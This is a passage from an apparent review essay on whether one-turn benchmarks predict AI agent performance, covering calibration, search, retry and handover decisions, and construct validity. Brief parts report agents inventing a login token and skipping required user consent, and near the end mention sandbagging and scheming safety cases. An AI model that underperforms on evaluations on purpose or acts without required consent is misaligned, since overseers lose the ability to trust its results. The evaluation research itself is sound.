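*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models on five general benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. The general benchmarks were MMLU and BBH for knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and EvalPlus for programming. The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, and the retail and airline parts of a successor to τ-bench. Some models lacked scores on some benchmarks. The correlations between general and agent scores were mostly weak, and more of them were negative than positive. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 30 points.

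The general scores come from base models, before the training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools, and the agent scores come from versions of the same models after that training. A company that put more effort into agent training could therefore have raised its model's agent score without changing the general one.

This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the same study found a much stronger correlation despite it. Qin and colleagues wrote their own one-turn questions from records of agent work. A question might show the first steps of a software repair and ask the model to choose the next one. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. At least four models from the first comparison were missing from this one, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the strong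 correlation suggests that the one-turn format is less of an obstacle than the content of the questions, and that a question answered once and without tools can be informative if it tests a decision agents face.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three one-turn benchmarks with very long inputs (LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR) and on four kinds of agent work (search, coding, reasoning and tool use). It reports weak correlations between the benchmark and agent scores, except for a moderate one between MRCR and reasoning. The reasoning tasks supply long documents and no tools of their own, so they are close to a one-turn test.

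However, Li and colleagues correlated the absolute differences in score between pairs of models, not the scores themselves. If one model beats another by 20 points on the first test and loses to it by 20 points on the second, both differences count as 20 points. The correlation therefore can't show whether models rank in the same order on both tests.

Across the ten models, the study's published averages give a correlation of about 0.69 between long-input scores and agent scores when each agent benchmark supplies only its own tools. The correlation is about 0.46 when the agent has to choose from a shared set of tools for every kind of task. With only ten models, the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best long-input average, 68.8, but averaged only 32.4 as an agent with the shared tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48.8 on long inputs and 45.0 as an agent.

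*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos from settings where agents might work, such as websites, games and robotics. It tests 22 models and compares how some of them rank on these questions with how they rank on three general tests. The rank correlations were 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). The paper concludes that strong results on general tests don't reliably predict ability as an agent. But AgentVQA is itself a one-turn test, so these correlations compare one-turn tests with each other.

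The comparison with real agent runs was much more favourable. Across 12 models, scores on AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on one part of SpatialWorld, a benchmark where agents act in simulated environments. The correlations were lower for its other subjects. As with Qin and colleagues' questions about agent work, the one-turn test predicted best when its subject matched the agent's task.

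AgentVQA also shows that a model's rank depends on whether hidden reasoning is on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0% with high reasoning effort, tying for third among the 22 entries, and 38.2% with reasoning off, placing 17th. A one-turn ranking made with one setting may therefore be of little use for predicting how agents perform with the other.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Qin and colleagues used the average over a whole benchmark, where every question counts equally. PACE keeps only the few questions that track agent scores. It also uses negative correlations, provided they hold for models outside the fitted set. The results are compatible because 100 carefully chosen questions from other tests can predict agent performance well even if the overall MMLU score predicts it poorly.

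Saturated tests make whole-benchmark averages less informative. When models miss only a few questions, wrong reference answers and occasional slips account for more of the differences between their scores. Questions that every model gets right don't affect the correlation, since they add the same amount to every score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis that judged nearly half of 60 benchmarks to be saturated.

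The range of models matters too. Suppose a one-turn test has a correlation of r with agent scores across a wide range of models. An evaluator then looks at a narrower group, where the standard deviation of the one-turn scores is only a fraction u of what it was. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

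If one-turn scores and agent performance have a correlation of 0.9 across a group of models, halving the spread of the one-turn scores lowers it to 0.72, and cutting the spread to a fifth lowers it to 0.38. Most of the models in Qin and colleagues' study scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, so the same tests might predict agent performance much better across a group that included weak models.

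Chance can turn a positive correlation negative, although a narrow range can't. With 12 models and two unrelated tests, the measured correlation would fall between −0.58 and 0.58 in 95% of samples. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that training for general knowledge makes a model a worse agent.

Across a wide range of models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers call this shared variation a general factor, a term from the study of human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five one-turn tests and found that a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

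The general factor can make a one-turn test predictive even if the test and the agent's task share no specific skill. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variation in one-turn test scores, their correlation with the factor is √0.75, or 0.87. If it accounts for 50% of the variation in agent benchmark scores, their correlation with it is √0.50, or 0.71. If the two tests have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.87 × 0.71, or 0.61. Among models with the same general ability, that correlation is zero. This may be why visual puzzles can help predict software repairs, and why one-turn tests are least useful for choosing between models of similar general ability.

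Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. If so, a one-turn score could correctly rank a large model above a small one but miss what makes one large model a better agent than another. The number of factors depends on the tests and the method. *One Capability or Many?* cites another analysis that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks.

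### The order, the score and the task

Predicting which of two models is better is easier than predicting a new model's score, because predictions that are all ten points too high still put the models in the right order. PACE does both fairly well, but its predicted scores apply only to agents run in OpenHands. Its average error is 3.8 points, whereas Starace found that changing the scaffold can change the same model's score by up to 28 points.

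New models may also be harder to predict than the 14 in the study. Song and colleagues warn that errors could grow when a new model has a different architecture or training method, and they recommend updating the set of known models regularly. Developers could train on the chosen questions once they are public. Keeping the questions secret or drawing new ones for each evaluation would reduce that risk.

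PACE predicts only a model's average over a whole benchmark, but a user with a particular job needs to know how likely the agent is to complete that job. If PACE predicts 70% for a model on SWE-bench Verified, the natural forecast for each of the 500 tasks is also 70%. That forecast could be calibrated, like the flat model's confidence in the first section, but it wouldn't distinguish an easy repair from one the model will never manage. Forecasting individual tasks would require information about each task, such as the agent's own confidence that it will succeed.

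### Does calibration carry over?

All four studies compare success rates. None of them tests whether the models with the best one-turn calibration are also the best calibrated as agents, which a ranking by success rate can't show.

Some earlier results give reason for doubt. OpenAI's o3 was better calibrated than o1 on Humanity's Last Exam but worse on GSM8K, so calibration rankings can reverse even between two one-turn tests. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-V3's calibration error was 13 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's without search but only one point higher in the versions with search. The two models' ranking stayed the same, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

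A proper test would give many models the same tasks with and without tools, and compare the two calibration rankings. It would also have to separate calibration from accuracy. Among overconfident models, the more accurate ones tend to have lower calibration error, so the calibration rankings could agree just because the accuracy rankings do. Comparing the models' AUROC rankings too would help show whether this had happened.

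## Can confidence tell a model when to search, retry or hand over?

A search, a second attempt or a handover to a person is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by enough to justify its cost. Let a be the probability of success without the extra step and b the probability with it, and measure the cost as a fraction of the value of success. The rule is to take the step when

b − a > cost

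*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this rule for a system that can pass a question from a cheap model to an expensive one. One-turn confidence estimates a, so it supplies only half of what the rule requires. In the example below, a search costs 5% of the value of a right answer.

| Question | Chance of success unaided | Chance of success with search | Gain (points) | Worth a search? |
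|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 50 | Yes |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | No |
| C | 60% | 85% | 25 | Yes |
| D | 90% | 80% | −10 | No |

A and B have the same unaided confidence, but of the two, only A is worth a search. If the budget allows two searches, choosing the questions with the lowest confidence means searching for A and B, which adds 0.5 right answers on average, while searching for A and C adds 0.75.

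A model's confidence in its unaided answer is a good enough guide when the questions with the lowest confidence are also the ones that gain most from help. This happens, for example, if the model has the same 80% chance of answering every question correctly with search, because the gain is then 80% minus its chance without search. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence can fail as a guide when the model taking over is a specialist that does well on only some questions, since many low-confidence questions then gain nothing from being handed over.

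### Whether to search

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answer the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice of whether to call the tool. A question counted as needing the tool if the model's unaided answer fell below a set standard. The tool's usefulness was the score with it minus the score without it. The researchers also asked the models whether they needed help, without describing the tool. They treated a voluntary call as a sign that the model expected the tool to be useful.

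Three of the six tasks used web search and three used a calculator. In the main search task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other entities from real ChatGPT conversations. The score is the average percentage of claims that an automated fact-checker accepted. The figures in brackets are how often each model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
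|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 76 | 72 (30%) | 81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 81 | 80 (56%) | 88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 68 | 82 | 82 (95%) | 87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 58 | 70 | 70 (100%) | 83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 70 | 83 | 70 (0%) | 88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 | 80 | 80 (92%) | 85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 (32%) | 94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 13 points. Llama always searched. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and gained nothing overall. The hindsight column is an unrealistic standard because it takes the better of two scores that vary partly by chance. The researchers repeated the task for gpt-oss-120b with three other search providers and got similar results.

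Search often failed to improve inadequate answers, and it sometimes made good ones worse. gpt-oss-120b's unaided paragraph was inadequate for 350 entities, and only 44% of these moved into a higher scoring band with search. The unaided paragraph was already good for another 150, and 32% of these fell into a lower band with search. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the colour and got every claim right. With search, it received results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote a paragraph that was only 58% correct. Some of the other declines are probably noise, since answers selected for a high score tend to score lower on a second measurement.

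Qwen3-30B-IT and Llama3.2-3B both scored 0% when squaring numbers of up to 40 digits without a calculator. Given one, both chose to use it on every problem, but Qwen got 95% right and Llama still got none. Perfectly calibrated confidence in their unaided answers would have been the same for both models, even though the calculator helped only Qwen.

The models were unreliable judges of whether they needed to search and whether searching would help. Their answers about whether they needed help changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. When the prompt stated the price of a search and how many more the budget allowed, most models exceeded the budget. Still, letting a model choose sometimes improved its results. On a set of questions from real users, gpt-oss-120b scored 57% when it decided for itself whether to search, compared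 with 53% when it never searched and 45% when it always did.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the open models' internal states. The classifier that predicted whether a search was needed was more accurate than most models' own reports. When searches were limited to 40% of the entities, choosing those entities with this classifier raised the scores of five models by 2 to 5 points and left gpt-oss-120b's unchanged. The comparison favours the classifier, because it could rank all the entities before any search, while the models' own calls were counted in order until the limit was reached. Classifiers that predicted whether a search would be useful were less reliable, even with a description of the tool, since a model's internal state before a search can reflect what the model knows but not what the search will return.

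If a tool is dependable, predicting whether a model needs it may be enough to decide when to call it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 environments whose tasks range from simple sums to questions about invented events, which a model can answer only by using the tool. A classifier trained on internal states predicted which tasks a model would fail without the tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. Steering the models with these predictions cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by only 1.7%. These tools reliably supply what the model lacks, so a call usually helps on tasks the model would otherwise fail, but web search is less dependable.

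### Whether to try again

The decision to retry depends on the chance that the current answer is right, so the useful confidence estimate is the one made after the attempt. In *BrowseConf*, two agents stated their confidence after seeing their search results. Both were overconfident, but almost none of their answers below 70% confidence were right, so retrying those questions risked losing few correct answers.

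The method submits an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise starts another attempt, up to a limit of ten. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it submits the answer with the highest confidence. The researchers set the threshold on a separate set of search questions, using the lowest value above which answers were more accurate than average by a chosen margin. In one version, each attempt starts from scratch. In others, the agent receives a summary of the previous attempt or an instruction to avoid its earlier answers. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

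| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry, starting afresh | 52.1% (3.8) | 41.3% (5.7) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 40.1% (5.6) |
| Retry, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) |

The best retry method beat both kinds of voting with at most about half as many attempts. On BrowseComp-ZH, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly lower with the best retry method (59.2%) than with either kind of voting (59.9%), though the retries took only 3.4 attempts on average. Perfect selection from ten attempts (pass@10) would have scored about 70% on BrowseComp for both agents, so the confidence-based method still missed many right answers.

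The agents' instructions may have made low confidence especially informative. The agents were told to assume that every question had an answer and never to report that they couldn't find one. An agent that had found nothing therefore had to guess, and it could show this only by giving a low confidence score.

Low confidence shows that the current answer is probably wrong, but not that another attempt will fix it. When retries started from scratch, each one added an average of 6.6 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At the same price per attempt, retries could be worthwhile for gpt-oss-120b but too expensive for DeepSeek-V3.1.

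An agent can also retry without using confidence. *Glasseek* (2026) restarts its agent only if the agent uses up 500 turns without answering, and allows up to four restarts. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 54.5% to 61.6%. The rule needs no confidence threshold, but it doesn't restart an agent that finishes with a wrong answer.

### Whether to hand over

The rule is simpler when the alternative is a person who is always right. If an agent acts with probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a mistake. It should hand over when this exceeds the cost of a handover, or equivalently when

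p < 1 − (cost of a handover / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake costs four times as much as a handover, and the person taking over is always right, a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is optimal for calibrated confidence and that a constant bias adds to the cost. For example, an agent that is overconfident by 10 points would act on cases where its real chance of being right is only 65%. If the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold for a calibrated agent falls to 65%, because a handover removes less risk.

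The researchers tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that kind of case. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision over. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither threshold was wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify how bad a mistake would be.

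When the prompt did say that a mistake was four times as bad as a handover, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time, barely better than the 62% without this information. Reasoning alone didn't help either, but reasoning with this information raised the figure to 79%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the model made almost no errors, even on a kind of decision that the training had left out. But the prompt still supplied the model's chance of success. Without that number, the model made one up and was right only about 84% of the time, so it had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate the probability itself.

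A developer can also set the threshold from observed errors. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) does this for a simulated sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote. Ordinary code calculates the prices and sends any decision that breaks a pricing rule to a manager. For the rest, a model answers in one step, and the system uses the token probabilities of the options as the model's confidence. Liu and Du chose the lowest thresholds that kept errors among accepted decisions to 10% on 300 practice episodes. On new episodes, the system settled 38% of decisions automatically, and 10.6% of those were wrong. It sent another 19.5% of decisions to the salesperson and 42.5% to the manager.

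Even when the average error rate is 10%, individual decisions can be much riskier. Because the probabilities were well calibrated, a decision just above the 73.9% threshold for committing to a quote had about a 26% chance of being wrong. By the cost formula, acting on it makes sense only if a mistake costs less than about 3.8 times as much as a handover.

The same system consulted a second model before turning to the salesperson. This rarely changed a decision, so it mostly added delay, even though the first model's low confidence correctly indicated uncertainty.

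In a long task, the threshold may also need to change during the work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats each moment as a choice between continuing and handing over. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy uses a threshold on the estimated chance of success, and that this threshold varies over time. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and the method needs an estimate that improves during the run. Many coding agents' forecasts do not improve in this way.

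### Another meaning of "calibration"

Agents also have to know when to ask for a missing detail, refuse an impossible request or get permission. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" to mean choosing the right kind of action in such situations, and distinguish this from the calibration of probabilities. They tested 26 models on 800 conversations that required tools. The user left out a necessary detail in 200 of these, and a necessary function was temporarily unavailable in another 200.

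The researchers compared the benchmark's pass rate with how often the model took the right kind of action at least once in the conversation.

| Model | Overall pass rate (%) | Detail missing: asked, passed (%) | Function missing: refused, passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 71.8 | 19.5, 65.5 | 10.0, 73.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4 | 85.5, 62.5 | 37.0, 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6 | 44.0, 41.5 | 65.5, 52.0 |

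xLAM-2-8b, a model specialised in tool use, passed far more often than it took the right kind of action, so passing doesn't require the right kind of action. This is because the benchmark supplies the missing item on the next turn and mainly checks the final result. In one conversation, an agent made up the login token "my_token", received the real one a turn later and still passed. The measure of right actions is itself lenient, since it relies partly on keywords and gives credit for a question asked at the wrong moment.

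The same problem occurs with permission. In simulated airline customer service, the written policy requires the user's consent before any change to the database, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent obtained it. GPT-5.4 obtained consent for all of its changes, while Qwen3-14B did so for only 29%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried making models reconsider suspicious tool calls. The models then asked or refused more often, but their pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the open models, most of these interventions came on turns where a tool call was the right action. None of these results involves stated confidence, so a model could do well on this test and still give badly calibrated percentages.

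### When a ranking is enough

A threshold uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it can help only if that order is better than chance. If an agent's scores were all half as high, halving the threshold would leave every decision unchanged. This is why overconfident agents can still benefit from *BrowseConf*, and why Claude 3.5 Sonnet could earn more in the contract experiment by becoming more selective, without ranking the contracts any better.

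The confidence threshold for searching, retrying or handing over has to come from data that match the agent's setting, because the agent's accuracy at a given confidence level may depend, for example, on the quality of its search engine.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy with a weak search engine | Accuracy with a strong search engine |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 90% |
| 85% | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 5% | 40% |

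If a mistake is twice as bad as a handover to a reliable person, the agent should act only when its real chance of being right is above 50%. Its stated confidence is always above 50%, so applying that threshold to it directly would mean never handing over. With the weak search engine, the agent should act only at 95% stated confidence, while with the strong one it should also act at 85%. Confidence ranks the answers identically in both settings, but a threshold tuned with the strong engine would make the agent act on answers given with 85% confidence, which are right only 30% of the time with the weak one. The threshold would also have to change if mistakes became more or less serious. With calibrated confidence, the developer could calculate the new threshold instead of tuning it again.

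Even a good ranking of answers by their chance of being right may not show where a search or retry would help most. Failures cluster on the same tasks, so some of the lowest-confidence questions will be ones the agent never solves. To find out where retries help, a developer can run them on a sample of questions at every confidence level and record how often the final answer improves and how often it gets worse. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a direct estimate of b − a.

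## Which claims does a one-turn design license?

A one-turn test that finds a model overconfident by 20 points doesn't provide enough evidence for a developer to conclude that an agent built on the model will be overconfident too, or for a newspaper to report that AI in general is overconfident.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but a researcher who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. For example, it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. In further hypothetical studies, the scores correlate with friends'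 ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely.

Proneness to anxiety is a construct, an attribute that researchers have to infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. The further studies are evidence of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl distinguish from content, predictive and concurrent validity. Content validity requires the test items to be a fair sample of the tasks of interest. Predictive validity requires the scores to correlate with an outcome measured later, and concurrent validity requires them to correlate with one measured at the same time.

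### Starting from the claim

A test that supports one claim may not support another, so Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, ask evaluators of AI to state their claim first. Evaluators then decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't, and work out what evidence the claim needs.

Their main example is GPQA, a test of postgraduate science questions. An evaluator who claims that a model can answer other multiple-choice questions of this kind has to show that the test covers the subjects fairly and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). Claiming that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a PhD qualifying exam also requires evidence that the two scores are correlated. A claim about general reasoning needs the same kind of evidence as the anxiety example. GPQA may be too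 narrow to support this last claim and still be good evidence for the others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework to evaluations of dangerous properties such as situational awareness.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, a comparison needed to support a claim about agents. The review stops at 2024, so it misses most of the recent agent benchmarks.

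The table applies the claim-first approach to six conclusions that people might draw from a one-turn test.

| Claim | Does a one-turn test support it? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is calibrated on questions like these, under this protocol | Yes, directly | A fair sample of questions and enough of them |
| Model A is better calibrated than model B under this protocol | Yes, if the gap is larger than chance would produce | A check that the conditions don't favour one model |
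| The model can do X | Yes, if it succeeds | A check for guessing and memorised answers |
| The model cannot do X | No | A serious attempt to get the best out of the model, including with tools |
| The deployed agent is calibrated | No | The agent's own confidence and results |
| The model lacks knowledge of its own abilities | Only weakly | Other signs of self-knowledge |

Even the claim about "questions like these" can be wrong. Bean and colleagues point out that contestants take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME results wouldn't predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers.

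*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows why it isn't sufficient. Its developers kept questions that certain models had got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage against a newer model that takes the same test. Calibration error also depends on accuracy, so a model can have a lower error just by knowing more.

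### A lower bound on ability

If a model does a task in one attempt without tools, it can do the task. The main other explanations for its success are a lucky guess, a memorised answer and a grading error. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), if a model without the ability would succeed with probability ε, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 1/ε. One right answer to a question with four options multiplies the odds by only 4, since a guess would succeed a quarter of the time. Five right answers to unrelated four-option questions multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024.

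A one-turn score also tells us something about agents, because an ideal agent could ignore its tools and answer directly. For the same model and questions,

best possible success rate with tools ≥ best possible success rate without tools ≥ one-turn success rate

Apart from sampling error, the one-turn score is a lower bound on what the best agent could achieve, provided that the agent has at least as large a budget, its scaffold lets it submit its first answer, and the grading and the task are the same in both cases. A model's score for describing software repairs, for example, is not a lower bound on its score for carrying them out, because these are different tasks.

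A deployed agent may fall below the bound, because real agents don't always know when to ignore their tools. Let a be the model's accuracy without tools, f the share of its wrong answers that tools correct, and g the share of its right answers that tools spoil. Then

accuracy with tools = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

Suppose tools correct half of the wrong answers and spoil a tenth of the right ones. A model with 60% accuracy improves to 74%, but a model with 90% accuracy drops to 86%, because it has more right answers to lose. DeepSeek-R1's fall in accuracy with search on BrowseComp-ZH shows that such losses can be large in practice.

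The ideal-agent argument can't be used to infer a real agent's calibration error. An ideal agent could match the model's one-turn calibration by ignoring its tools, but this shows only that a low error is possible. A low error is possible for any agent, since it can get an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero by stating its average success rate on every task.

That error can be higher or lower than the one-turn figure. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question and gets 50% right, so its ECE is 20 points. If tools raise its accuracy to 70% and its confidence stays the same, the ECE falls to zero. If accuracy rises to 95%, the model becomes underconfident and the ECE rises to 25 points.

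### Ruling out an ability

Some decisions depend on what a model cannot do. A company may want to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of claiming that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

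A failed one-turn test is weak evidence for a claim this broad. Kaur gives a formula for tests that try to draw harmful output from a model, and it works equally well for abilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a model with the ability succeeds on one trial under the test's conditions, and q₀ the chance that a model without it does. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that the model has the ability by

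[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The table starts from a 50% belief that the model has the ability and assumes that a model without it never succeeds.

| Chance that a capable model succeeds on each trial | Belief after 10 failures | Belief after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 47% | 27% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes an ability that the model can show only with tools, so even a million failures on a one-turn test would leave the belief at 50%. Failures tend to cluster on the same tasks, so 100 failures are usually weaker evidence than the table suggests.

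Elicitation makes a failure more informative by raising the chance that a capable model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools such as a command line, scaffolds, and picking the best of several answers as elicitation techniques. According to the institute, research has found that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips them could badly underestimate what a skilled user would get from the model.

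Researchers disagree about how much elicitation can establish. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities, but not upper bounds with current methods. Kaur is more optimistic about tests that separate capable models from incapable ones. If a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine.

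The 90% is hard to know. Evaluators can estimate it for methods they have tried on models with known abilities, but not for a technique that someone invents next year. A thorough attempt therefore supports only the narrower claim that skilled people with certain tools and a certain budget could not get the model to do the task. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this possibility in its case against Google DeepMind's argument, and adds that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

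One-turn tests are much better at showing that something is rare under their own conditions. By Kaur's calculation, 299 independent responses without any harmful output rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such responses. Both results apply only to the prompts and settings in the test, so they don't cover an attacker who tries something else.

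### Does poor calibration show a lack of self-knowledge?

A model may have poor one-turn calibration because it lacks information about when it is wrong, or because it has that information but learned during training to state high confidence anyway. The wording of the confidence request could also be responsible, or the test could contain unusually many questions that provoke confident mistakes, as HLE tends to because of how its questions were selected.

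Cronbach and Meehl would handle this by setting out what else should be true if the model had self-knowledge, then checking whether it is. They call this set of predicted relationships a nomological network. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that developers should design one before writing any test questions.

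Freiesleben prefers this approach to two later ones. The causal account, which Denny Borsboom defends, requires that an ability exist inside the model and cause its test scores. Freiesleben considers this too hard to show for language models, because research on their internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours. Under the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence must justify each interpretation and use of a score. This avoids the question of what exists inside the model, but Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means.

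A network for self-knowledge might include these predictions:

| If a model knows its own abilities | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| It is right more often when its confidence is higher | Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers |
| It declines or searches more often on questions it would get wrong | It searches at random, or always, or never |
| Its forecast rises when it gets a tool that helps | Its forecast ignores the tool |
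| Its confidence stays about the same when the request has different wording | A small change in wording moves it by 20 points |

Existing evidence only partly fits this network. Gemini 4 Carbon declined many factual questions and was usually right when it answered, which suggests some self-knowledge. But o3's confidence on simple mathematics changed a great deal when the prompt asked it to justify the number. Researchers have also found well-calibrated estimates of accuracy in the internal states of models whose stated confidence was poorly calibrated. These results are compatible with a very high ECE, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models know nothing about their own abilities.

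Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that when a nomological network's predictions fail, the fault may lie with one of the tests or with the researchers' idea of the construct. Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. Freiesleben also recommends starting from theories of human psychology, but accepts that they may need revision for language models. The idea of the construct deserves some doubt here too, because stated confidence and internal signs of accuracy differ so widely in models that it may be better to treat them as separate abilities than as two measures of one.

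Users deciding when to trust an agent need evidence that its confidence predicts its success on similar work, but they often don't need a theory of what that confidence represents.

### The case for one-turn tests

One-turn tests also keep more of the surrounding software out of the result than agent evaluations do. So if the score rises between two releases on the same questions and prompt, a better model is the most likely explanation.

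This also makes the results easier to reproduce. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime, so it was impossible to tell whether the scores were comparable.

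They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed its methods. The four papers on conventional benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, averaged 0.66, while the eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost or identified its exact software environment in a form that could not later change. The audit was small and had one scorer. The original SWE-bench paper also received a zero for scaffold description, although it tested models directly and had no scaffold. Still, an agent evaluation has more parts to document, and each undocumented part is a possible reason for two scores to differ.

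One-turn tests are also cheap enough to supply the thousands of answers that a precise calibration curve needs.

A model's unaided knowledge is also worth measuring for its own sake. Many people use models without tools, and even an agent with a search engine relies on its own knowledge to notice a bad result. An agent with a rough date for Sputnik's launch can reject a page that puts it in 1975.

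Bean and colleagues recommend testing such component skills separately, because a combined score can hide which one is missing. A model might fail a multi-step task because it lacks a fact, reasons badly or can't follow the required format. To isolate formatting failures, they suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. For GSM8K, they suggest having the model answer with a mathematical expression that the grading software then calculates. This would remove arithmetic errors from a test of reasoning without turning the model into an agent.

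For dangerous abilities, success in one turn can be more worrying than success with an elaborate scaffold. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what people with different levels of skill and resources could do with a model. A plain question is close to what the least skilled of these people would try, so if it works, almost anyone with access to the model can repeat it.

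### A crossed design

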